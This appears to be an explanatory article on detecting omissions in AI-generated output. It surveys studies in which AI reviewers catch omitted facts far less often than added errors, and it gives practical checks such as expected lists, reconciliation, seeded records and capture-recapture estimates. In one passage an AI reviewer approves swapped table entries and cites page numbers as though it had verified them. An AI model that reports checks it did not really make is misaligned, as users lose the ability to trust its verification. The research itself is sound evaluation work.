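Across 16 models and two sets of short Python tasks, disagreement among a model's programs for the same task revealed 69% and 66% of the tasks on which the model made errors. Where the programs never disagreed, they were still wrong on an average of 19% of inputs in the first set and 5% in the second, compared with 30% and 11% across all tasks. Agreement was therefore evidence of correctness, but far from proof. Generating 50 programs instead of ten raised GPT-4o's detection rate on the first set from 72% to 81%.

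More test inputs can't remove this limit. The sampling formula applies here too, so if 59 random comparisons find no difference, we can be 95% confident that the programs disagree less than 5% of the time. But these comparisons don't measure how often the programs make the same mistake.

Agreement between two programs is weaker evidence that their answer is right when they share more errors, and the user rarely knows how many they share. Suppose each program is wrong on 20% of tasks, and when both are wrong they give the same answer 60% of the time, as in Kim and colleagues' test. If their errors are independent, 3.6% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If each is wrong on 60% of the tasks the other gets wrong, 9% are. In either case, if a task has only one right answer, disagreement proves that at least one program is wrong.

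When a task allows several reasonable answers, disagreement between agents shows where the instructions are incomplete. One agent might count a fall in the hospital car park and another might leave it out. Neither has made a programming mistake, but the authority now knows it has to decide whether such falls count.

For the nurses' course, the authority could ask a colleague, or an agent built on a different model, to repeat the analysis from the original reports without seeing the first script. The authority should then compare the two sets of results hospital by hospital, because errors can cancel out in an average. Where the results differ, someone can check that hospital's report. But if both analyses omit the four hospitals that published late, both will show the same false 14% reduction.

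## Why do reviewers miss what has been left out?

A reviewer could compare all 108 rows of the falls table with the reports they came from, find every figure correct, and never learn that twelve hospitals are missing. Checking the output against the source finds wrong content, because the reviewer can look up each statement. To find an omission, the reviewer has to go through the source, decide what the output should contain, and look for each item. This usually takes longer, because a source tends to be longer than what someone makes from it. It also requires judgement, since a summary is supposed to leave things out. For the falls table, the reviewer can find the missing hospitals by checking the rows against a list of all 120. A conversation between a doctor and a patient comes with no list of the facts that a note about it must record, so the reviewer has to know what belongs there.

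### Extra items and missing items

Answer keys list every answer that counts as correct, and AI models now write many of them. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) added extra items to some keys, removed items from others, and had models review them. The models caught the extra items six to seven times as often as the missing ones, but they also flagged problems in some correct keys. With those false alarms subtracted, the models caught 30% of the extra items and 9% of the missing ones, and the 9% could be due to chance.

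Chen and colleagues argue that a reviewer can challenge an extra item because it is on the page, but has to think of a missing item unaided, which is the same task as writing the answer key. Models are worse at that task than at judging items one by one. In one test, models received a short list of words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". The largest model in the main series had an F1 score of 77% when it judged the words individually and 48% when it had to list all the words that fit. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the right items and names few wrong ones. These models answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 could reason, the gap almost disappeared, but this worked reliably only where a simple rule defined the right answers.

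A review that only removes doubtful items can make an answer key worse, because it will delete some correct answers along with the wrong ones and never add the missing ones.

### Missing lines in a poem

A reviewer who has the complete original should find omissions much more easily. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers deleted, and asked what was missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed code changes. A simple program could solve the task by comparing the two versions, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged an F1 of 71%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70% and GPT-4o 42%. No model scored above 40% on the code changes. Models tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing.

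Three of the models then had to find lines that the researchers had inserted. They scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code, compared with 30–74% and 29–36% for deleted lines. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the inserted lines came from Harry Potter and stand out in a code change even to a reader who has never seen the original code.

Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss omissions because of attention, the mechanism by which most language models relate each piece of text to the others. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves nothing to attend to. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 67% to 83%, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 36% to 52%. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show where to look and how many lines are missing, which would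 help any reader. Nor are the markers a practical remedy, since anyone who could place them would already have found the omissions.

These models all date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably score higher. But the task was easier than most reviewing, because the remaining text matched the original word for word. A summary or a data dictionary rewords its source, so a reviewer has to recognise the same fact in different words.

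### Notes with a known omission

AI scribes listen to medical consultations and write the clinical notes. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in these notes. The usual automated check is an AI reviewer that reads the transcript and the note and reports any problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such reviewers find omissions.

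The researchers first needed notes that were certain to lack a particular fact. Notes written by clinicians seemed unsuitable as a standard for completeness, because AI models compared 98 of them with their transcripts and found material discrepancies in every one, averaging about 11 per note in one collection and 7 in the other.

The team therefore built its own standard from the transcripts. For each consultation, a model listed the facts that a complete note should contain and supported each with a quotation. Other models checked the lists, and the team discarded any that still had serious problems after one revision. In a test on consultations whose facts people had already written down, this method recovered 646 of 650. The team then repaired each clinical note until it matched its list, and made copies of the repaired note with a single error in each.

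Facts were difficult to delete because about a third of them appeared in more than one place in the notes. When the team tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed a later check, mostly because the fact was still somewhere in the notes or the note no longer read naturally.

The finished benchmark has 500 pairs of notes. In 298 pairs the flawed note has an omission, and in the other 202 it has an added or altered statement. The consultations were acted, simulated or written for the purpose, so no real patients were involved.

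### Close to a coin flip

Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of an AI reviewer, which differed in three ways. All of them checked whether the transcript supported the note, and some also looked for missing information. Some answered yes or no, and others gave a score from 0 to 10. Some judged each note once, and others combined eight judgments.

The first measure was how often a reviewer rated the flawed note below the same note without the flaw, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The eight versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

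Even these figures overstate performance in real use, where a reviewer sees one note and has no intact copy to compare it with. The version that ranked omissions best flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the intact ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Two others flagged 40–42% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged 32% of the intact notes.

All eight versions used the same GPT model. When the team ran two of them on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the better one scored 0.96 for added or altered content and 0.68 for omissions. It flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and only 2% of the intact ones. So a different model can find more omissions, but it still detected them less well than added or altered content.

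### Why rewording and repetition helped so little

One prompt in the study, taken from a commercial product, included an instruction that omissions are not errors. Deleting that instruction didn't help. Replacing it with a request to report clinically significant omissions raised the share of flawed notes flagged from 16% to 26%, while the share of intact notes flagged stayed at 12%. The reviewer still missed about three-quarters of the flawed notes. In the eight main versions, a request to look for missing information mostly made the reviewer flag more notes, both flawed and intact.

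Judging each note eight times raised the best version's ranking score for omissions only from 0.59 to 0.63. Repetition cancels random mistakes, as it did in the Towers of Hanoi experiment. But if a reviewer overlooks the missing allergy on nearly every reading, combining the readings will not correct the mistake.

Fox and colleagues think these remedies failed because the question "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing specific to check. Their search for a better prompt supports this. They used an optimiser, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the changes that score well. Its apparent gains vanished on notes it hadn't used, but one of its prompts required the reviewer to list the transcript's facts and then look for each one in the note. The reviewer did poorly with that prompt at first because it had to answer without reasoning and within 1,024 tokens, which left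 little room for the list. With reasoning and 12,000 tokens, the reviewer using this prompt detected more omissions than anything else in the study at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

So the tight limits explain part of the failure. Reasoning also helped a reviewer with an ordinary prompt, raising its score for omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. But it improved the detection of added and altered content too, so omissions were still harder to detect.

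### Asking about one fact at a time

The team's own method also breaks the open question into specific ones. A model that never sees the note lists the important facts in the transcript, usually about 39. Another model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity. A reviewer then decides whether each fact is in the note, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

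| | Separate fact list | Single long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Intact notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the user receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score |

The single prompt finds more at a tenth of the cost, but its user has to reread the whole note to learn what is missing. With the separate list, the user might see "clindamycin allergy" and can check it in seconds.

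The fact list alone provides only part of the benefit. On a smaller set of notes, an ordinary reviewer scored 0.57 for omissions. Giving it the fact list but still asking for one overall score raised this to 0.63, while asking for a verdict on every fact raised it to 0.79. One missing fact barely changes an overall score when dozens of others are present. Intact notes contained 95.3% of their listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, so a threshold on that percentage separates them poorly. At the same false-alarm rate, flagging every note with a missing critical fact caught 20.6% of the flawed notes, while using the percentage threshold caught 7.6%.

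Both methods are much more useful when they raise a flag than when they don't, because a note that passes is only slightly more likely to be complete than one nobody has reviewed. Suppose that 100 of 300 notes have an omission. The separate list would flag about 25 of those and 5 of the intact notes, so five flags in six would be right. But 75 of the 270 unflagged notes, or 28%, would still have an omission, compared with 33% of all 300. With the single prompt, 25% of the unflagged notes would have one.

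The rates also changed when the team tried both methods on 261 notes by three commercial scribes. The separate list flagged 52% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 22% of the notes in which an earlier audit had found none. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%. Some of those false alarms may be omissions that the audit missed. After the team reset the single prompt's threshold for these notes, the rates fell to 32% and 5%. Anyone who adopts such a method should therefore calibrate it on their own documents.

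A fact list is also a poor way to find wrong content, because an invented statement doesn't remove anything from the list. The separate list scored only 0.66 on added or altered content, so users need another check for such errors.

There are reasons to be cautious about the fact list's results. Fox, the lead author, works for Composo, a company that sells evaluation tools, and the team designed the list itself. The method also resembles the way the team built the benchmark, which might favour it. A simpler recipe with different prompts and a different model to extract the facts ranked the pairs at least as well, which is evidence against that concern. A physician who judged ten disagreements between the fact list and an ordinary reviewer sided with the fact list every time, but the physician was one of the authors. No independent clinicians have confirmed that the missing facts would count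 as failures in real records. The team has published its benchmark and prompts, so others can test them.

### Facts recorded twice

Both methods failed when the main record of a fact was gone but the note restated it elsewhere. The separate list flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind. The single prompt flagged four, which is close to its false-alarm rate.

Such a note still contains the fact, but in 55 of the 61 cases in the full benchmark, the surviving mention was under a different heading. Suppose a note mentions a penicillin allergy in the reasoning behind the treatment plan but not in the list of allergies. A doctor who checks only that list before prescribing won't see it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they haven't tested this.

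Documentation for data can have the same fault. If the falls script has a comment warning that it drops rows with blanks, but the data dictionary has no such warning, a reviewer who sees both files may conclude that the warning exists. An analyst who opens only the dictionary won't see it.

### Errors that a reviewer could have looked up

A false statement is easier to find than an omission only if the reviewer compares the statement with the source. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second reviewer of a table of data that a person had extracted from ten documents about health and urban planning. They put wrong dates, wrong categories and unrelated sentences into the table, and swapped the contents of two columns and of some rows. They gave the model the original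 documents and told it to compare them carefully with the table.

The model found 2 of the 39 errors, a wrong date and an unrelated sentence. It approved all the swapped entries and cited page numbers as evidence that they were correct, which a user might reasonably have taken as proof that it had checked. The trial was small and used a 2024 model, which was given five documents at a time with deliberately simple prompts, so current models may do much better. A user can apply the same test to any AI reviewer by swapping two rows and seeing whether it flags the swap.

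The researchers also had the model extract the data itself, using two sets of instructions. By their scoring, more than 90% of what it extracted was correct, but it recovered less than 25% of what it should have. Some of the rest was in the table, but under the wrong heading. For the main findings, the person had extracted 206 relevant passages, while the model extracted 26 with one set of instructions and 47 with the other. Someone who checked only the passages in the model's table would have had little idea how much was missing.

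### Do people miss omissions too?

Human reviewers miss many omissions, but it's less clear that they miss them more often than other errors. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. The researchers had put a factual error or harmful omission in four of the drafts. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with each fault. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. As Fox and colleagues describe the results, the physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and of the factual errors.

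Fox and colleagues take this as a sign that the asymmetry may be specific to AI reviewers. A physician who has answered many similar messages may expect a warning about side effects and notice when a draft doesn't have one. That experience could supply the list of expected facts that the AI reviewers lacked.

The experiment can't establish this, however. With only four faulty drafts, a single unusually easy or hard one could hide a real difference. Fox and colleagues also note that the physicians had no source document. They therefore couldn't look up either false or missing statements, which removed the main advantage that wrong content normally gives a reviewer. People who check a table against its original reports might well show the same asymmetry as the models.

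Having the source seems to help people find omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. That is about twice the rate in Biro's experiment, although the tasks were different, and the clinicians still missed about half.

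## Which checks find records and facts missing from generated data?

As in the example of the missing hospitals, lost records can make a result wrong even when every remaining record is right. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 biopsy reports, 100 of them positive. An agent's script is supposed to extract the result from each one, but it skips 40 very long reports. Positive reports tend to be longer because they describe what the pathologist found, and 25 of the 40 are positive. The table then has 960 correct rows, 75 of them positive, which gives a positive rate of 7.8% instead of 10%.

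If the script had dropped 40 reports at random, about four would have been positive and the rate would have stayed close to 10%. The error depends on how many records are missing and how much they differ from the rest:

true rate − measured rate = share missing × (rate among the missing − rate among the rest)

Here the error is 4% × (62.5% − 7.8%), or about 2.2 percentage points. A user who knows that 40 reports are missing, but not what they contain, can still work out that the true rate is between 7.5% (if none of them were positive) and 11.5% (if all of them were). Without knowing that any are missing, the user has no reason to doubt the 7.8%.

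A program can find missing records in seconds by comparing the output with a list or a count.

### Expected lists and counts

The easiest check is to write down what the output should contain before the agent starts. For the biopsies, this is the list of 1,000 report numbers in the hospital's records system. The list must come from a source other than the agent's work, because an agent that lists the files it opened will leave out the ones it couldn't open. Comparing the output with the list will show which listed reports are missing, but it won't catch a report the hospital never registered.

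Missing daily records can be found by comparing the dates in the data with the calendar. In *A Task-Oriented Multi-Agent Framework for Complex Wearable Health Analysis*, Yang (2026) had an AI model invent fitness-tracker records for 10,000 imaginary users, covering 1 to 30 March 2026. A program then checked that each user had at least 20 daily records and regenerated the records if not, so a user with ten missing days would pass. Yang acknowledges that the check doesn't test whether the dates are continuous or the values plausible.

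Yang uses the generated dataset to test AI systems with questions such as how many steps a user took between two dates. The answer key comes from the same records, so if a day is missing from the dataset, it is missing from the key too, and a system that adds up the incomplete data is marked correct.

Reconciliation compares what went into a step with what came out. If 1,000 reports go in and 960 rows come out, somebody has to account for the other 40. A step may have good reasons to exclude records, but the rows kept and excluded should add up to the number that went in. Counting after every step also shows which step lost records, but not which records are missing or whether the remaining rows have gaps.

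A control total, which is a sum that should match a figure from another source, can reveal some missing records and facts. For example, if a hospital prints the number of falls each month and an annual total, the twelve extracted monthly figures should add up to the printed total.

Price, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *HUGO-CS*, checked that the ingredients of each powder added up to 100% in a dataset about cold spraying, which coats or repairs metal parts by firing powder at them faster than sound. This check works less well when a paper gives the main metal only as "the balance" and the program calculates that figure itself. If the AI model misses the 4% copper in an aluminium powder, the program adds the 4% to the aluminium and the total is still 100%.

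### The cases that England lost in 2020

In autumn 2020, an automated pipeline in England lost almost 16,000 positive COVID-19 tests, and nobody noticed for about a week. An AI-written script could easily repeat the fault, though AI had no part in this one.

The BBC's *Covid*, a news report from that October, traces the loss to an old Excel format. Laboratories sent their results as text files, and Public Health England's software copied them into Excel templates for uploading to a central system. Each template could hold about 65,000 rows. Every test took up several rows, so a template held only about 1,400 cases, and the software left off the rest. Between 25 September and 2 October, the official figures showed 50,786 cases and omitted another 15,841, nearly a quarter of the total.

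Towards the end of that week, the government was reporting roughly 7,000 cases a day when the true number was about 10,000. Either figure would have been plausible in a growing epidemic.

In a letter published by UK Parliament, Dido Harding, who ran the contact-tracing service, denied that the old format was to blame. Harding wrote that the system hadn't uploaded some Excel files because they exceeded a size limit. *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, an economics paper about the episode, supports the BBC's account that the spreadsheet cut off cases at its row limit. Either way, the agency could have found the loss by comparing the number of positive tests the laboratories sent with the number that arrived.

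Harding's letter also shows why a pipeline can fail without anyone changing it. The limit became a problem because testing had increased, and about three-quarters of the missing cases should have appeared in the last three days. The service already had several automated and manual checks.

An MP asked the health secretary, Matt Hancock, to publish charts of how the data flowed, according to *Monday 5th October 2020* (2020) in Hansard, the official record of debates. Hancock replied that a chart would not necessarily have shown a file-size limit. He was probably right. A chart shows where the data should go, so someone still has to count the records that arrive.

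The people who tested positive got their results on time, but the service was late in tracing their contacts. Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, put the average delay at three days. They found some evidence of extra infections outside the home but no significant difference in hospital admissions or deaths. An earlier model had suggested up to a third more infections and 30–40% more deaths. The study covered only the contacts that people reported, so it may have missed some infections.

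### Matching identifiers both ways

Input and output counts can match even when records are missing, because duplicates can make up the difference. If 1,200 records go in and 1,200 come out, 30 could be missing and another 30 could appear twice.

A program can find missing records by looking up every input identifier in the output. It should then look up every output identifier in the input, which reveals invented records and misread identifiers. Neither search finds duplicates, because their identifiers are genuine, so the program also has to count how often each identifier occurs in the output. These checks take a few lines of code.

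Looking for gaps in the identifiers only works if the original identifiers survive. Yang's software created the imaginary users in batches, merged the batches and then renumbered everyone in sequence. If a batch had lost users 301 to 310, the next users would have been given their numbers, leaving no gap. The total would still be ten short, but nobody could tell which users were missing. Keeping the original number in one column and putting the new one in another is safer.

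Some sources share no reliable identifier. Findlater and colleagues looked for 15,861 laboratory records in a contact-tracing system by matching combinations of health-service number, name, date of birth and postcode, and found 15,467. The other 394 might have been missing from the tracing system or recorded differently there, and someone would have to check them to find out which.

A matching source identifier shows only that something from that source reached the output. If a paper describes eight experiments and the table contains only three, the paper's identifier still matches.

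### What a blank means

A blank cell can mean that the source doesn't give the fact, that the model searched for it and didn't find it, or that the program never read the page. Using a separate code for each case prevents mistakes like the one caused by the false data dictionary entry, which led an analyst to treat twelve hospitals' missing fall counts as zero.

| Code | What happened | What to do |
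|---|---|---|
| Absent in source | Someone confirmed that the source doesn't give the fact | Treat it as unreported |
| Not found | The model searched the full text without success | Check a sample by hand |
| Failed | The file didn't open, or the program cut the text short | Fix the problem and run it again |

Ordinary code should assign the label "failed", because a model that receives half of a report may process it as if it were complete. A check outside the extraction should confirm the label "absent in source", because a model that overlooks a fact will also label it absent.

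Price and colleagues point out that when their model left out a field in the cold-spray dataset, either the paper didn't mention it or the model had missed it. For optional processes, the model first had to answer yes or no. If it answered no and left out the details, the program filled them with blanks. This saves a lot of work, but a wrong "no" replaces all the details of a real process with blanks that look correct.

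With the codes in place, the user can compare missing rates across groups, since a low overall rate can include a high rate in one group. In the biopsy example, 4% of all reports are missing, but if 200 of the 1,000 reports are long, the script has lost 20% of the long reports and none of the others. The groups must be based on something also known about the missing records, such as their length or date, so the user needs the expected list to make the comparison.

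Comparing types of testing site would have revealed much more about England's lost cases than comparing regions. All the lost cases came from community sites and none from hospitals, but they were spread across regions roughly in proportion to the level of infection. It makes sense to start by grouping records by whatever affects how the pipeline handles them, such as length, file format, supplier and date.

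### Logs of skipped and shortened input

A pipeline should record every item it skips and every text it cuts short, with the reason. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (Shabih, Näsström and colleagues, 2026) gives such a record for a system that collects data on a promising type of solar cell. Over 106 days, the software scanned 91,387 newly published papers and picked out 1,940 candidates. It then dropped 101 whose identifiers it couldn't trace, 1,348 that failed a stricter search, and 180 that were reviews or theoretical studies. The counts add up, leaving 311 papers.

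Only 75 of the 311 relevant papers were freely available, so the other 236 contributed nothing. If the papers behind a paywall describe different kinds of cell from the free ones, trends in this feed's data will be wrong for the same reason as the 7.8% rate.

Journal feeds often contain shortened summaries. The team found that applying the strict search to these summaries alone would have yielded 13 usable papers, and that fetching the full abstracts first yielded another 62.

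A log shows what a filter removed but not whether the removal was correct. To exclude simulation studies, the software rejects any paper whose title or abstract uses terms such as "machine learning" or "molecular dynamics". This will also remove some laboratory studies that included a simulation. The counts also can't show how many of the 89,447 papers that the first search rejected were relevant.

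Output can also be cut short. In the cold-spray project, the model's answers for 37 papers were unreadable, in some cases because they had reached the maximum length, and the longest answers were affected most often. People then extracted the data by hand and found 261 experiments in 33 of these papers, or about eight each, compared with an average of 3.9 across the dataset. A pipeline that skipped unreadable answers would have tended to lose the papers with the most data.

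### Sampling from the source

Some questions can't be settled with lists and logs, so somebody may still need to check a sample by hand. Auditors choose where to draw a sample based on the error they are looking for. Under International Standard on Auditing 330, they check whether recorded items are real by selecting items from the accounts and looking for evidence of them. To check whether the accounts are complete, they select items that ought to be there, such as debts shown on suppliers' invoices, and look for them in the accounts.

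Checking a sample of rows from the biopsy table won't reveal missing reports, because they have no rows. A reviewer who picks 60 of the 1,000 original reports at random and looks for each one in the table has a 92% chance of picking at least one of the 40 that are missing.

A check for missing data can easily sample the wrong papers without anyone noticing. To measure how much their model missed, Price and colleagues extracted data by hand from 20 papers, drawn at random from those their other checks hadn't flagged. The model had found 69 of the 80 experiments in them, or 86%. But their breakdown implies that all 20 came from papers where the model had already found at least one experiment. The model had produced no usable data from 2,273 of the 3,347 papers it read, and people later found experiments in 68 of those. Most of the others were probably irrelevant, but the 86% doesn't cover them.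 A random sample of those papers would give an estimate of how many the model had wrongly set aside.

The solar-cell team had a related problem, because its thirteen experts checked entries that an early version of the pipeline had already filled in. They could add missing solar cells, but an expert who starts from a filled-in form may overlook the same ones the software missed. Because the reference answers came from these checks, the measured completeness may be somewhat too high, although the team settled disagreements between experts afterwards. Shabih and colleagues also prioritized accuracy over completeness, and their system doesn't read figures or supplementary files.

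### How much AI extraction misses

Most measurements of missing items come from systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question and combine their results. The two relevant rates are recall, the share of items in the sources that the extraction found, and precision, the share of extracted items that are right.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on six reviews in progress. Versions of Claude extracted the data, and a person checked the results. The comparison covered 9,341 items from 63 studies, according to the preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*. *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* tested two OpenAI models. The table also includes the 20 cold-spray papers.

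| Test | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gartlehner and colleagues, model plus human check | 89.4% | 98.9% |
| Price and colleagues, whole experiments | 86.3% | 89.6% |
| Price and colleagues, details of each experiment | 79.1% | 85.0% |
| *Automating the data extraction process*, GPT-4o | 74.4% | 69.1% |
| *Automating the data extraction process*, o3 | 74.9% | 75.7% |

In Gartlehner and colleagues' test, about 106 of every 1,000 items that should have been in the data were missing, while 11 of every 1,000 extracted items were wrong. The human check probably explains some of this gap, because looking up the extracted items corrects wrong values but may not reveal missing ones. Missing items were also the most common error among people who worked without AI, and their overall error rate was slightly higher (11.0%, against 9.0% with AI).

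*What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found high precision and poor recall in every model it tested. Customised prompts raised recall by up to 15%, which helped more than asking a model to reconsider its answer or combining several models. But in the GPT-4o and o3 results, wrong values were about as common as omissions, so omissions aren't always the main problem.

These studies used different data and definitions, so the table isn't a ranking. Most of the models are also more than a year old. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (2026) notes that most tests of AI extraction have covered a single model, a small dataset or a single run.

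### Asking how many facts there should be

Unlike records, facts inside a document don't usually have identifiers, so there is often no expected list to match them with. One solution is to list the facts and check each one, as the study of clinical notes did. Price and colleagues used a method that takes less work and needs only a number.

They asked the model how many experiments each paper described and which properties the researchers had measured, but not what the results were. Papers usually give this information in their methods section, so the model could answer even when the results appeared only in charts, which the pipeline couldn't read. If a paper described eight experiments and the model had extracted three, five were probably missing.

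The team sent the 69 papers with the largest gaps to people, who found 554 missing experiments. This was almost half of the 1,148 experiments that people added to the dataset, and those 1,148 make up 26% of the finished version. In 32 of the 69 papers, the first extraction had found nothing. At the project's average of 91 minutes per paper, extracting data from 69 papers takes about 105 hours, compared with about 1,700 for all 1,124 papers in the dataset.

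The method still left gaps. It gave more weight to properties that few papers report, such as strength, than to commonly reported ones such as hardness. In one paper, the check detected that four hardness results from a chart were missing, but the omission scored only 0.09, far below the 2.5 threshold for human review. The check also counted only results, not the conditions behind them, such as the dimensions of test pieces. These dimensions often appear only in drawings, and the model got just 61–74% of them right.

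### Seeded records

A seeded record is a known record planted in the input to see if it reaches the output. Suppose the hospital adds 50 made-up biopsy reports to its 1,000 real ones, and 45 of the 50 appear correctly in the table. The pipeline's recall on such reports is then about 90%, with a 95% confidence range of 78% to 97%. The made-up reports need reserved numbers so that a program can remove them before anyone calculates the rate.

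The estimate is more reliable the more closely the planted records resemble the real ones. If all 50 are short, they will all come through even if the script drops long records. A few should be as long as the longest real reports, and others should be scans or have results in unusual places. They also shouldn't look artificial, or an agent might treat them differently. To check for missing facts inside documents, a user can add a result to a copy of a real report and see if the extraction picks it up.

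Adding seeds to every file also provides a permanent check for lost records. If every laboratory file in 2020 had ended with a planted test result, that result would have gone missing as soon as a spreadsheet filled up or a file became too large to upload.

### Estimating omissions from two extractions

Comparing two separate extractions can give an estimate of what both missed, without planting anything. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by marking and releasing some, then checking what share of a second catch has marks.

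Suppose one extraction finds 180 side effects in a set of medical reports and another finds 160, with 144 appearing in both. The second extraction found 144 of the first one's 180, or 80%. If it found 80% of all the side effects, its 160 are 80% of the total, so the total is 200:

estimated total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both = (180 × 160) / 144 = 200

Together the two extractions found 196 side effects (180 + 160 − 144), so about four are missing from both. The comparison also lists the 52 side effects that only one extraction found, which a person can look up.

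The formula assumes that the second extraction is equally likely to find a side effect whether or not the first one found it. If both extractions tend to miss the same side effects, the estimated total is too low. Suppose the reports contain another 50 side effects that appear only in charts, which neither extraction can read. The true total is now 250, but the extractions still find 180 and 160, with 144 in common. The formula still gives 200, which implies that only four are missing, when 54 are.

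Other mistakes push the estimate up. If the program fails to match 14 shared side effects because the two extractions word them differently, the overlap falls to 130 and the estimate rises to about 222. Invented items also raise it, because they add to one extraction's count and rarely match anything in the other. So somebody should check the matching and remove invented items before using the formula.

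A recent test shows how far off the estimate can be with two AI models. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro separately extracted 48 items from each of eight knee surgery studies, 384 items in all. GPT-5.2 was fully correct on 328 items, Gemini on 326, and both on 315. Most of the errors were omissions of minor details.

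If we count a fully correct item as found, the formula gives an estimated total of 339.5. At least one model was right on 339 items, so the estimate suggests that almost nothing is missing. (The study's abstract says 365 items, but its detailed results add up to 339.) Yet neither model was fully correct on 45 of the 384 items, compared with the eight or so expected if their errors had been independent. The estimate missed nearly all of these 45, though some were wrong or incomplete answers rather than complete omissions, and eight studies is a small sample.

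The estimate is therefore more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If the matching is sound, a high estimate probably means that many items are missing, but a low estimate may only mean that both extractions miss the same items.

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, requires two people to extract outcome data independently. People can also miss the same data, but a person who opens the original PDF can see charts that a text-only pipeline leaves out. A user who can run only one extra extraction should therefore run it on the original documents instead of the same converted text.
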